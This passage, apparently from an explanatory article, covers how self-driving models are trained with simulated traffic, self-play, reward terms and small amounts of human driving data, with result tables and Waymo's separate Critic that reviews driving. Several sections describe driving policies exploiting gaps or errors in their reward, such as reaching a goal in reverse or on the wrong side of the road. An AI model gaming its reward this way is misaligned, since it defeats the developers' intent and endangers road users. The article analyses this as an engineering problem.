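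Researchers can check simulated traffic against real records. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* reports 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres in a simulated roundabout, compared with 1.21 at the real one. The simulation also reproduced the mix of crash types and severities in police reports. This is good evidence that traffic models can represent human mistakes, at least at one roundabout, but weaker evidence about how people would react to a self-driving car that does something no human driver would.

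In self-play, copies of the driving model control the other vehicles, so training doesn't require a separate traffic model. *TerraTransfer++* trains its teacher this way on real road maps, without recorded paths, starting positions, goals or traffic. The vehicles react to one another, but they may develop conventions that work only among themselves.

### Scores that leave things out

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt et al., 2026) warns that a model rewarded only for reaching its destination safely could learn to drive there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Developers can penalize an unwanted habit, but only if they anticipate it. GIGAFLOW, an earlier self-play system, needed nine individually tuned reward terms to produce natural driving.

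DriveZero's teacher was trained with a detailed reward, but the terms Wang lists don't include red lights. The teacher still obeyed traffic lights in 99.6% of the original scenes in a difficult test from NAVSIM's second version, perhaps because running a red light can cause a collision, which the reward does penalise. The training goals also come from places the human driver reached, so if the driver waited at a light, the teacher's goal may have been at the stop line.

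The teacher did much worse on a measure of comfort that checks whether successive plans agree. It scored 18.2 out of 100 in those scenes, while an older planner that had learned from human paths scored 79.1. DriveZero's reward includes comfort, but evidently not agreement between successive plans.

Reinforcement learning can also exploit errors in a score, as can a search through thousands of paths. Wang's search reduces this risk slightly by changing the teacher's action only when the predicted improvement exceeds a fixed margin. The margin filters out small errors but not large ones, such as those caused by simulating a driver who always gives way.

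### Keeping the model close to human driving

Human demonstrations can supply conventions that a reward leaves out. Cornelisse and colleagues first trained a small network on human driving by behaviour cloning. They then trained a second network by self-play, rewarding it for reaching its goal and penalising it for collisions or leaving the road. They also penalised it more the further its choices departed from those of the first network.

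They tested the result among replayed human traffic. The table counts only collisions that the model caused.

| Human driving used | Training | Collisions caused | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Self-play | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | Self-play kept close to human driving | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | Self-play kept close to human driving | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | Self-play kept close to human driving | 0.6% | 1.2% |
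| 30 hours | Self-play kept close to human driving | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| 52 days | Imitation, with closed-loop tuning | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Adding half an hour of human driving to self-play cut these collisions by two-thirds, and more data made little difference. A developer who needs so little data could choose it carefully, for instance by hiring a few excellent drivers. But the model left the road more often than with self-play alone, and the replayed traffic couldn't respond to its driving.

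The constraint can also preserve human faults. In one common form, the best compromise for a single decision gives each action a probability proportional to:

p · exp(R / λ)

Here p is the action's probability under the imitation-trained model, R is its reward, and λ is the strength of the constraint. Suppose 80% of drivers brake late behind the van and crash (R = −1), while 20% brake promptly (R = 0). After training on the reward, the model brakes promptly 23% of the time under a strong constraint (λ = 5), 40% with λ = 1, and 97% with λ = 0.2.

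If the imitation-trained model gives prompt braking a probability p of zero, no reward can make up for it. A developer might therefore want a strong constraint in ordinary traffic, where human conventions are useful, and a weak one in emergencies. Lu and colleagues' method does something like this, because its imitation term applies only to recorded situations. Cornelisse and colleagues apply their constraint in every situation the model encounters, including emergencies that half an hour of demonstrations is unlikely to contain.

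### What recorded driving still supplies

These systems all reduce their dependence on human demonstrations, but most still use recordings of human driving in other ways.

| System | Copies human driving? | Other uses of recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Yes, throughout training | Scenes and surrounding traffic |
| *World Engine* | Yes, at first, then stays close to the result | Scenes to rebuild and vary |
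| Cornelisse and colleagues | As little as 30 minutes, as a constraint | Starting positions and goals |
| DriveZero | No | Scenes, goals, some traffic and camera images |
| *TerraTransfer++*'s teacher | No | None |

Waymo's August 2026 account of its practice discusses simulation and automated judgement much more than demonstrations. The company uses closed-loop simulation to find rare events and make reinforcement learning possible. A separate AI system, the Critic, looks for bad driving in millions of road miles each week and tens of billions of simulated ones. Waymo says that without the Critic, the driving system would risk "grading its own homework". Inside the car, another system checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws.

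Waymo says it combines the Critic with "calibrated driving data" to measure driving quality, but doesn't say how much of that data comes from human drivers. Readers therefore can't tell from its account how much Waymo's cars still learn by imitation. Waymo does say that the Critic leaves the most complex cases for human engineers to judge.
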